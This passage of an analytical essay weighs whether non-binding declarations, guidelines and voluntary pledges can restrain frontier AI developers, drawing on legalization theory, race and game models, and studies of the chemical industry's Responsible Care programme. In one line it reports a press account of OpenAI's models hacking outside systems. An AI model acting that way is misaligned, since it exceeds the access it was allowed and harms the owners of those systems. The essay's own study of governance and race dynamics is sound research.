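# Non-binding declarations and guidelines as a check on AI developers' commercial incentives

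## What non-binding instruments are and what they are meant to restrain

Soft law consists of written norms that state what ought to be done but create no legal obligation a court can enforce. Hard law, such as treaties and statutes, is binding, and breaching it has legal consequences. Governments and companies have responded to the risks of advanced AI mostly with soft law. The United Nations has passed resolutions, groups of governments have issued joint declarations and guidelines, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have signed or published promises of their own. Much of this soft law aims to get developers to take more care, and sometimes more time, than they would if they considered only revenue and their rivals.

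Definitions of soft law differ. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, includes anything that sets substantive expectations that government cannot directly enforce, even ethical rules that engineers code into a machine. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, also include an insurer's conditions for coverage and a journal's conditions for publishing research. Judging whether a text works is easier if the written norm is kept separate from the means of enforcing it. For example, a code of conduct is soft law, and an insurer's refusal to cover a company that ignores the code is a means of enforcing it.

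### A line of degree

Soft and hard law differ by degree. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, identify three properties, each of which can be strong or weak independently of the others. Obligation is whether the parties accept a rule as legally binding, so that a state injured by a breach can bring a claim and ask for reparation. Precision is how little room a rule leaves for reasonable disagreement about what it requires. Delegation is whether the parties have given a third party, such as a court, the power to interpret the rule and settle disputes. The table gives some of their examples. They warn that "high" and "low" are crude labels for continuous scales.

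| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on patents, copyright and trade secrets | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, a plan for sustainable development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
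| Helsinki Final Act on security and cooperation in Europe (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven, the club of large industrial democracies | Low | Low | Low |

Whether a text is binding does not determine how much it demands or how exact it is. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is a binding treaty, yet its parties undertake little more than to take steps towards the rights it lists. The Helsinki Final Act is fairly detailed, but its signatories specified that it could not be registered with the UN, to make clear that it was not a treaty.

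A vague rule is not always weak. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who usually go 50 miles an hour. A sign reading "drive slowly" may slow them more than a limit of 55 would, if they take "slowly" to mean ten miles an hour below their usual speed.

That only works with drivers who want to comply. In most areas of international affairs, as Abbott and colleagues point out, the actors an imprecise norm is supposed to govern also interpret it, and loose wording lets them read it in their own favour. AI texts tend to be loose. Marchant found that most of the provisions he surveyed were general, and thought some of this unavoidable while the technology was moving so fast. Researchers at Arizona State University collected 634 AI soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, and according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, only about 30% of them publicly mentioned any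 mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That figure is generous, since it counts internal committees and indicators as mechanisms. It also covers only the first wave of AI principles, not the pledges and codes that came after 2019.

### What a General Assembly resolution can do

A resolution is a formal decision of a body such as the UN General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote. Under Articles 10, 11, 13 and 14 of the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty, the Assembly may discuss almost anything and "make recommendations". It can bind members only on the running of the organisation. It approves the budget and divides the cost among the members, and a state two full years behind on its payments loses its vote unless the Assembly excuses it. Besides the budget, the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* entry lists elections to UN councils and the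 admission, suspension and expulsion of members as binding decisions, and treats the rest as recommendations. A resolution on AI is advice to governments, not companies, and it affects a developer only if a government acts on it.

Resolutions have still acquired legal weight, chiefly through customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe that the law requires it. *Identification of customary international law* (2019), a UN General Assembly resolution, contains conclusions on the subject by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, though the Assembly only "takes note" of them. According to the Commission, a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it may be evidence that a rule exists or help one to develop. A provision in a resolution may also reflect custom if states already generally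 act that way out of a sense of legal duty.

Under other conclusions, only the practice of states, and in certain cases of international organisations, can create custom. The conduct of companies does not count, though it may be relevant in assessing what states do. Even if every frontier developer followed a resolution to the letter, that alone would not make it law. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming is not bound by it for as long as it keeps objecting, so the governments that host the leading developers could avoid being bound.

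According to the UN's published record of the debate, one speaker in the Commission objected to so modest a role for resolutions. The speaker argued that the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, had treated a whole Assembly declaration, on friendly relations between states, as customary law, while the draft conclusions treated such texts only as evidence of it.

The Court's own cases show that Assembly resolutions can gain legal weight, though this can take decades. Burri and Trinidad (2021) trace the Court's reliance on resolutions about self-determination from the Namibia opinion of 1971, through Western Sahara in 1975, to the Chagos opinion of 2019, which they think took that reliance further. According to the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019), the Assembly adopted resolution 1514,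 its declaration on independence for colonial peoples, in December 1960. In November 1965 the United Kingdom detached the Chagos islands from its colony of Mauritius to make way for a military base. The Assembly objected within weeks, and again on 20 December 1966. Ten days later the United Kingdom concluded the base agreement with the United States, and between 1967 and 1973 it removed the islanders or kept them from returning. The Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion in 2017, and in 2019 the Court concluded that the United Kingdom had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius.

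*Declaration of Judge Salam* notes that his fellow judges regarded resolution 1514 as a defining moment. Salam thought the resolution was binding for a different reason, namely that the Security Council had endorsed it in its own resolutions. His argument is close to what lawyers call a legal hook, a binding rule that gives a non-binding text legal effect by referring to it.

The Chagos case is discouraging for anyone who wants a text to affect a decision before it is made. The resolutions did matter to judges, but only half a century after the government had done what it wanted. Admittedly, the desire for a Cold War military base was a stronger motive than most.

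### How the World Trade Organization differs

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the usual example of enforceable international law. Its agreements bind member governments, and a government that believes another has broken them can complain to a panel of adjudicators. If the panel finds a breach and the losing government keeps its policy, the WTO can authorise the winner to withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Abbott and colleagues class this as self-help that the law permits but limits, since the retaliation must be proportionate. The pressure comes from exporters in the losing country, who suffer the tariffs and complain to their own government. Only governments can bring cases, so a company with a grievance must first persuade its own government, and rulings bind states, not companies. Writing in 2000, Abbott and colleagues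 thought the WTO's appellate tribunal had significant authority that was not yet fully proven. The United States later blocked the appointment of new members, and the tribunal stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, which let a losing government stall a case by appealing to a tribunal that could not hear it.

### Who adopts a text and who has to act

The party that writes a non-binding text is often not the one that would have to act on it, and how closely the two are connected affects how the text could influence a developer.

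States write some non-binding instruments for other states. Wallach and colleagues cite General Assembly resolutions 72/242 and 73/17, from its 2017 and 2018 sessions, in which the Assembly acknowledged that rapid technological change could help or harm sustainable development. The Assembly has since adopted resolutions on AI itself. A government has to pass a law, change what it buys or privately pressure a company before these resolutions affect an AI lab.

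In other cases governments address companies directly, without going through a legislature. In May 2023 the European Union and the United States were working through their joint Trade and Technology Council on a voluntary code of conduct for AI, which covered transparency and risk audits among other things. Companies have reason to follow such a code partly because a law may follow if they ignore it. According to Marchant, the British House of Lords recommended an ethical code for organisations that develop or use AI in April 2018, and added that the code could later provide the basis for statutory regulation.

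Companies also make promises of their own, known as voluntary commitments. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced seven principles for the company's AI work in June 2018. A safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, is a more technical promise of the same kind. The company writes the text, interprets it, judges its own compliance, and can rewrite it, so there is about as little delegation as possible on the scale of Abbott and colleagues. Such a promise may still be closer to legal enforcement than a UN resolution is. Marchant points out that governments already run enforcement programmes against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises a safeguard it does not apply could face action under them. He also lists business partners, insurers and funders who could make compliance a condition of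 their dealings. He proposes these as possibilities for AI and does not count how often anyone has used them.

### The incentives on the other side

Wallach and colleagues mention in passing the general worry that the corporations leading AI deployment act primarily on their duty to shareholders. This oversimplifies, because some developers are public benefit corporations, whose directors may legally weigh other aims. But the commercial pressure on developers does not depend much on their directors' legal duties.

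A developer spends most of the money for a model, on chips, electricity and staff, before the model earns any. Revenue starts at release, and a model earns most while it is at or near the front, before a rival releases something better. A month's delay therefore postpones income and also shortens the period when the model earns most. Investors add to the pressure because they expect growth, and a developer that misses its forecasts may have to pay more for the next round of funding, which it needs to train the next model.

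The precautions themselves cost money and time. Testing takes specialists and computing time that could have served customers. Protecting a model against theft means restricting who inside the company can access it, which slows researchers down. Governments face similar pressure. Marchant observes that they are reluctant to hold back a new technology during intense international competition.

Commercial incentives also favor some caution. Customers leave after a bad failure, and some of them sue. A developer that hopes to sell to banks or hospitals has reason to test its models even if no one has issued a declaration.

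An invented example shows what is left over. Suppose a further month of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $10 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear $1 billion through lawsuits and lost customers, and the month would cost the developer $50 million. To the developer the testing is worth 1% of $1 billion, which is $10 million. To everyone together it is worth 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. A developer that consults only its accounts releases the model, although the public would have been better off waiting. In general terms, the developer waits if

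*Δp × L > C*

where *Δp* is the reduction in the chance of an accident, *L* the loss that would fall on the developer and *C* the cost of delay. The public interest calls for the same sum with the whole harm, *H*, in place of *L*.

To change the developer's decision, a text would have to do at least one of four things. It could raise *L* if customers, insurers or courts came to treat a breach of the text as a fault. If the developer then expected to bear $6 billion of the harm, the month of testing would be worth $60 million to it and it would wait. The text could lower *C* if rivals waited too, because a large part of the cost of delay is ground lost to them. It might change the company's estimate of *Δp* by prompting tests that reveal a danger the managers had underrated. Or, if the managers care about *H* for its own sake, it could give the cautious ones an argument to use in the meeting.

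### The question

The main question about any declaration, guideline or pledge is whether and how it changes a decision that a developer would otherwise have made. Compliance alone does not show this, because a company may promise what it already does. It may also, as Marchant warns, adopt a text to look as if it is dealing with a problem. There is better evidence if the developer changed its behavior after signing, if developers that did not sign behaved differently over the same period, or if the company followed the text even when doing so was expensive.

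The same caution applies to binding rules. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalization, because building law's effects into the definition would make it impossible to ask whether law has any. They left open whether the difference between binding and non-binding texts matters much in practice when no strong third party judges breaches, but they noted that states choose their wording with great care, which suggests that states believe the difference matters.

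There are broadly three views on whether non-binding instruments can restrain AI developers. The first is that unenforced texts cannot restrain developers who compete with one another, because those who comply bear the cost and lose customers to those who don't. The second is that norms change what companies do even without legal force, through reputation, employees, customers and professional habit. The third is that a declaration works indirectly, when legislators, regulators or courts make its recommendations part of binding law, a process known as hardening.

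## The case that unenforced declarations cannot restrain competing developers

On this view, even a declaration signed in good faith won't restrain a developer later, when a rival may be about to release a better model. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes a choice between slowing down for safety and speeding up. If competitors hold back, the developer that speeds up gains a first-mover advantage and may capture the whole market. If competitors speed up, the developer that holds back becomes obsolete. Speeding up is the better commercial choice in both cases, so rivals' assurances don't change the developer's decision.

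### A game with two developers

In a hypothetical example, two developers each have a model almost ready for release and must decide whether to spend another three months testing it. If both test, each earns 10. If both skip the testing, each earns 8, because accidents put customers off AI in general. If only one skips, it earns 12 by reaching the market first, and the other earns 6.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
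|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 10 | 6 |
| Developer skips | 12 | 8 |

A developer that skips testing earns 12 instead of 10 if its rival tests, and 8 instead of 6 if its rival also skips. Skipping earns 2 more either way, so both developers skip and earn 8 each, although they would earn 10 each if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now let both developers sign a declaration that promises three months of testing. Every number in the table stays the same, and so does the decision. The promise holds only if breaking it costs more, on average, than the 2 it brings in:

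*p × F > 2*

where *p* is the chance that someone detects the breach and *F* is what the developer then loses. At a 40% chance of detection, the loss must exceed 5, half of what a developer earns when both keep their word. At 10% it must exceed 20, which is more than the model could earn under any outcome. The formula does not require a court. Losing customers or staff would do as well, if enough of them left.

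The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If only one has signed, it tests and earns 6 while the other skips testing and earns 12. A developer that expects to be the only signatory is better off not signing, since it would earn 8 if both skipped.

### What the published race models add

Researchers have built the same structure into models with less arbitrary payoffs. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two developers share a market worth *b* in each round in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost *c* and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*. A developer gains *c + b(s − 1)/[2(s + 1)]* by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. If the market is worth 6, safety costs 1 and unsafe developers move twice as fast, that gain is 2, as in the invented game. On product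 sales alone, though, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones, because neither pays for safety. Their shared interest in restraint must therefore come from something other than sales, such as the risk of disaster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that only one team can win. Each of *n* teams has an ability at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

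Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s × e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the trim adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

*s = μ / (e × n)*

with 1 as the ceiling. For two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 1, safety settles at 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls by half, neither cuts safety at all.

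Information raises the risk of disaster in this model. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, the model's formulas give a two-thirds chance of disaster whether each team knows only its own ability or every team's. This is a problem for declarations that ask developers to disclose more about their progress. Armstrong and colleagues allow for agreements that would move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, and for mergers and joint projects that would reduce enmity. But their model includes no way to enforce an agreement, because each team chooses only once and cannot respond to a breach.

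*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Each lab gains by arriving first but counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, though a catastrophe would destroy every lab's stake. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on research extends the transition to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrative, not as estimates. The paper's result is the gap between racing and the common limit, and the size of that gap varies with the inputs.

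When one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit disappears. Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, it does not slow the race even if every company keeps every promise, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Its audits could lower risk, though, by raising safety effort. Even a rule that forced every lab to put a quarter of its computing power into safety would cut the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%.

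Voluntary promises work in some of these models when they carry penalties. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), two developers can commit to act safely, and the commitment holds only if both agree. A developer that breaks it is slowed down, either by its partner, which also loses some speed by punishing it, or by an outside body such as the European Union. A developer that never commits may act unsafely without punishment. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that this arrangement led to high levels of socially beneficial behavior throughout the range of conditions in the model. This result is compatible with the view that unenforced declarations are useless, because signers in the model agree to be punished for breaking their commitment, and a summit declaration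 doesn't ask for that.

### Whether repeated declarations weaken one another

Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that each unenforced declaration weakens those that follow. He compares declarations to money that a central bank prints while the supply of goods and services stays the same. The first declaration on a subject may carry influence and the second may reinforce it, but by the tenth or twentieth, a new one adds little and may mainly signal that governments cannot move beyond declarations.

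The villagers in Aesop's fable stop listening because the boy lied, but Floridi says the danger here is real each time, and companies and officials stop responding because they have learned that no one acts on the warnings. He thinks this is reasonable. Without binding obligations, companies face the same payoffs as before. Since taking part requires nothing of them and refusing looks bad, they take part and change as little as they can. This is the earlier two-developer game with an added reason to sign.

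He doesn't object to all soft law. What he calls iterative soft law moves towards binding rules through successive versions, as decades of non-binding texts on data protection did before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Substitutive soft law takes the place of enforcement. To tell which kind a draft is, he would look for a review mechanism or expiry date, an explicit link to a later binding instrument with a timeline, specific responsibilities for identifiable actors, and some duty to monitor or report. A text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, though even one with all of them may fail if political will collapses. By this test, he classes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi as substitutive. He makes a partial exception for the AI principles of the OECD, a group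 of mostly rich countries, because its members already review one another's policies and the EU AI Act's drafting history refers to the principles.

The distinction is more convincing than the claim that credibility is wearing away. Floridi does not measure credibility. He relies on research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, such as tornado alerts, when nothing follows, and extends it to companies and governments by analogy. His closest historical evidence is the technology industry's self-regulation between 2004 and 2019, from Facebook's codes of conduct to Google's short-lived external council on AI. Floridi was an adviser to or member of the initiatives he names, and he concludes that none of them really changed what top executives did. But binding European law followed those codes, so the same history could support the view that soft law prepares the way for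 binding law. Floridi acknowledges that evidence of declarations making binding agreements more likely would refute him.

He is also inconsistent about safety frameworks. At one point he lists them among the self-assessed promises that suffer from inflation, and at another he says their consequences are built into the mechanism. The first description fits better as long as companies judge their own compliance.

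### The chemical industry's experience

The chemical industry is a better source of evidence than AI's short history on how competing companies behave after making promises. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched a program called Responsible Care. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The association required its members to join the program. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices, which called for improvements such as continually reducing waste but didn't state how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel a member but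 never had.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of the programme with non-members. They used the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires from plants above a certain size, covering 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. To score each plant, they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, calculated what a plant of its size and line of business would typically emit, and took the gap between that figure and its actual emissions. They averaged the scores of each company's plants and tracked how the average changed from year to year.

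Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies, and they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to be members, which is consistent with the suspicion that some joined to deflect criticism. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so many companies could point to large reductions whether or not they had joined. In Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

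Later studies estimated that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for differences between companies that chose to join and those that did not. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Using similar data, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 a year per 100 plants, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

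A plausible explanation is that an explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its workers, while emissions mostly affect other people. If so, members kept the parts of the promise that served their own interests. An AI developer might likewise honor a pledge to protect its models from theft more readily than a pledge to guard against harm to the public.

The association later tried to fix the lack of outside scrutiny by making independent certification mandatory from 2005, with members' audits due by the end of 2007. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*,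 studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

An early draft of the emissions study, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), helps to explain why. The auditors certified that a company had a management system, not that it had reached any level of emissions. By 2002 laws and regulations also covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so the programme had less to add. Audits can still help. The draft cites two careful studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cut pollution more than uncertified ones. In the two-developer game, an auditor can raise the chance of detection, but only for the things it checks, and detection matters little if no loss follows.

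Nobody can yet run a study like King and Lenox's on AI developers. King and Lenox could do theirs only because the law already required chemical plants to publish their emissions, and they doubted that such a study would be possible in many other industries.

### When restraint could hold without a court

The two-developer game happens once, whereas real developers release models repeatedly and can react to one another. Suppose both test until one catches the other skipping, after which neither ever tests again. The developer that was caught then earns 8 instead of 10 in every later round. If earnings in the next round are worth a fraction *δ* of the same earnings now, these losses add up to 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which replaces *F* in the threshold. If the rival always notices, the promise holds when *δ* is above one half. If it notices only 40% of the time, *δ* must be above about 0.71, the point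 at which the lost earnings reach 5.

Developers release models often, so ordinary impatience would hardly push *δ* that low, but a belief that the race is about to end would. A company that expects its next model to win the market permanently has no later rounds to lose, which is why people who think restraint is hopeless put so much weight on first-mover advantage.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on what their opponent had done before, which makes retaliation possible. But those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A pact may therefore be least effective at restraining the developer that most needs to catch up, although companies with boards and lawyers may behave differently from players in an idealised race.

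Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make the strongest theoretical case for restraint among firms that care only about profit. Two firms can change their speed at any moment, while safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of their top speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently. If they are level with each other and with safety research, keeping to its pace earns them at least as much as racing when

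*λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)*

where *λ* is the hazard of racing, expressed as a constant rate, and *α − β* is the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both race. If racing would raise profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half speed, pacing gives up 5 points of growth a year. It is then worth it to the pair only if racing carries a risk of disaster of about 5% a year or more.

Fudenberg and Koh find that, in equilibria where firms respond only to the current state of the race, low risk leads firms to race and high risk leads them to keep a slower pace. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are stable, and a firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. A declaration could help there, even with no penalty for breaking it, by giving each firm grounds to expect restraint. The same is true in the two-developer game if skipping tests while the rival tests earns 9 instead of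 12, perhaps because customers distrust an untested model. Each developer then does best by matching its rival, so it only needs confidence that the other will test.

Restraint is easier when there are fewer competitors. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams are safer than five, and in Gan's model each lab races harder as more labs join. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which another scholar judged highly successful. The Institute had fewer members, they faced less competition, and a government regulator could sanction offenders. Frontier developers are few, but they compete fiercely, and no Chinese company is among the six that signed the White House accord.

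Restraint also depends on developers seeing what their rivals do. Release dates are public, but mostly only the company itself knows how much testing it did before a release. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information instead makes restraint harder, because the teams in their model choose only once. Disclosure therefore helps developers keep a pact if they can respond to one another, but may only intensify the race if they can't.

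### What the game leaves out

The table of payoffs assumes that skipping is profitable, but it may not be if the developer bears enough of the cost of accidents itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that even where markets, liability and regulation reward care, competition can push companies to take less care than they otherwise would. How much less is an empirical question, but the game's payoffs are assumed.

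The game also treats testing as all or nothing. A real developer can cut testing from three months to six weeks, or test for the full period and ignore the results. If the promise is also loosely worded, *p* may be close to zero, and even a very large penalty has little effect.

The table shows only the two developers' earnings, so it cannot show whether three months of testing is worth the wait for the public, who bear the accidents but also lose three months' use of the model. The game also assumes that developers care only about money. Fudenberg and Koh make the same assumption, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about some of society's losses. In the game, a manager willing to give up 2 in earnings to avoid harming strangers is enough to change the decision, provided that the company lets that manager decide.

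## The case that non-binding norms change company conduct on their own

A developer depends on people who can refuse to deal with it. Customers can switch to a rival, engineers can resign, insurers can decline cover and investors can withhold their money. If enough of them care whether the developer keeps a promise, breaking it costs more than it earns, so the developer has a reason to keep it even if no court can enforce it.

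Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez have studied when non-binding norms change conduct. Marchant calls unenforceability the "Achilles' heel" of soft law. He and Gutierrez compiled the Arizona State review of 634 AI programmes, most of which publicly mentioned no means of enforcement. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site about the review, argues that each programme should include a reason to comply and a way to check compliance from the start. Few of the 634 were of a type that does this by design. Recommendations, strategies and statements of principle made up 502 of them, and only 16 were certification or voluntary programmes.

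Marchant's most frequent example is stem-cell research. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he explains that the top journals publish stem-cell work only if the scientists show that they followed agreed research standards, so editors enforce the standards by refusing papers. He thinks this works because the enforcement is credible and the standards seem legitimate to the people they govern. It also helps that scientists need the journals more than any journal needs a particular paper. AI developers don't need journals, so the enforcement has to come from someone else who controls something they want.

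### Customers, reporters and staff

In May 2024 Google added AI-written answers to its search results, and a viral post showed one recommending glue to keep cheese on pizza. Google then adjusted the feature. In 2019 the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors were listening to confidential recordings from Siri, its voice assistant. Apple apologised and began asking users to opt in. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) cites both cases as examples of the press regulating a company without a law. In both cases, though, the company could fix the fault without giving up the product.

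Their model makes clearer what this pressure depends on. A developer earns *b* from each user who adopts its product, and making the product safe costs *c* per user. Some users follow careful reporters, who judge a developer correctly with probability *q*. If *x* is the share of users who do so, the model's payoffs make safety the better choice when

*x × (2q − 1) × b > c*

Users who adopt every product or refuse every product put no pressure on the developer, because they treat safe and unsafe products alike. If half of all users follow reporters who are right 90% of the time, the developer will pay for safety as long as it costs less than 40% of what a user brings in. If the reporters are right only 60% of the time, the limit falls to 10%.

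The pressure can also undermine itself. Careful reporting costs users something, and users who believe that nearly every developer is safe have no reason to pay for it. Once they stop checking, unsafe products are again more profitable than safe ones.

Staff can impose a different loss, because a developer that drives away experienced engineers works more slowly. They can also tell outsiders what happens inside the company. Clauses in OpenAI's exit contracts used to prevent departing employees from disparaging it. As Correia da Fonseca and colleagues recount, OpenAI removed the clauses after the news site Vox exposed them in 2024. But staff objections may change nothing. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking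 outside systems. The public learned of the warnings only after the damage.

### A shared standard and disclosure

A written text helps all of these people because they can check a company's conduct against it. Anyone can notice that a company hasn't published a test report it promised before release, while a promise to take safety seriously is too vague to check. If several companies sign the same text, one that departs from it can no longer claim that everyone does the same. Marchant adds that in an injury lawsuit, a company's failure to follow a respected voluntary standard could be evidence that it didn't take reasonable care.

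Companies follow some standards without outside enforcement. A company that ignores a compatibility standard loses customers whose other equipment won't work with its products. Marchant thinks guidelines work best when, as here, every company has its own reason to follow them. Companies don't have this reason to test for dangerous capabilities, since a customer's software runs just as well on an untested model.

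Disclosure imposes no loss by itself, but it makes outsiders' judgements easier to reach and more accurate, which raises *q*. Transparency in general was the most common specific subject in the Arizona State review, appearing in 43% of programmes. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) reports a model in which press investigation of developers can lead to safe products and public trust even without effective regulators. It concludes that developers and regulators must be open about themselves as well as their AI systems. If a company decides for itself what to disclose, outsiders may know a lot about a model but little about who chose to release it, or why.

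### Buyers, insurers and investors

A large buyer can enforce a standard more easily than a consumer can. A bank or a government department can demand documents before it pays and spread the cost of checking them over a big order. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) argues that soft-law standards can promote responsible purchasing of AI. A developer that fails the buyer's standard loses the contract. If the buyer writes the standard into the contract, it becomes binding between them, although nobody else can enforce it.

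Insurers can do much the same. Marchant reports that some made risk-management programmes a condition of liability cover for nanotechnology companies. A developer that refuses such a condition has to pay claims itself. That matters little if its victims can't win in court or if the developer is rich enough to pay.

Investors could impose the largest loss by refusing to fund the next model, but so far they don't seem inclined to. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale contained both a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Shareholders can lose no more than their stake, so harm to everyone else hardly affects what they will pay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would delay its own sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". He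 may expect public shareholders to make caution harder, though companies have other reasons to delay a listing. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

### Speed of adoption

No one can hold a developer to a text that doesn't exist yet, so it matters how quickly norms can be written. Marchant's main argument for soft law is what he calls the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than legislatures can act. Fifteen years before his 2021 Carnegie Council article, he took part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. When he wrote the article, the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law can spread much faster. Gutierrez and Marchant reported for Brookings that about 90% of the AI soft law programmes they found dated from 2017 to 2019. A voluntary text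 can also apply across borders, which a national statute usually can't.

Writing non-binding norms quickly places no burden on developers, so speed alone doesn't pressure them. Marchant acknowledges that this speed also lets many bodies write overlapping and sometimes contradictory texts. He and Wendell Wallach proposed a coordinating committee to find the gaps and score the programmes. Without one, a developer can choose the least demanding text.

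### A model of promises that carry penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and three co-authors give a different reason to prefer voluntary promises. They compare a penalty on all unsafe work with the arrangement described in the previous section, which penalises only developers that break a promise to act safely. They worry that, because nobody knows in advance how dangerous a technology is, a blanket penalty may suppress work that is worth the risk.

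Two developers race for a prize that is much larger than anything they earn along the way. As in the earlier race model, a safe developer moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at a higher speed *s*, but here the unsafe one has a probability *r* of losing all its gains in a disaster. Two unsafe developers reach the prize *s* times as fast as two safe ones and keep it with probability 1 − *r*, so they do better if (1 − *r*)*s* is greater than 1. When *s* is 1.5, this holds for any *r* below one third.

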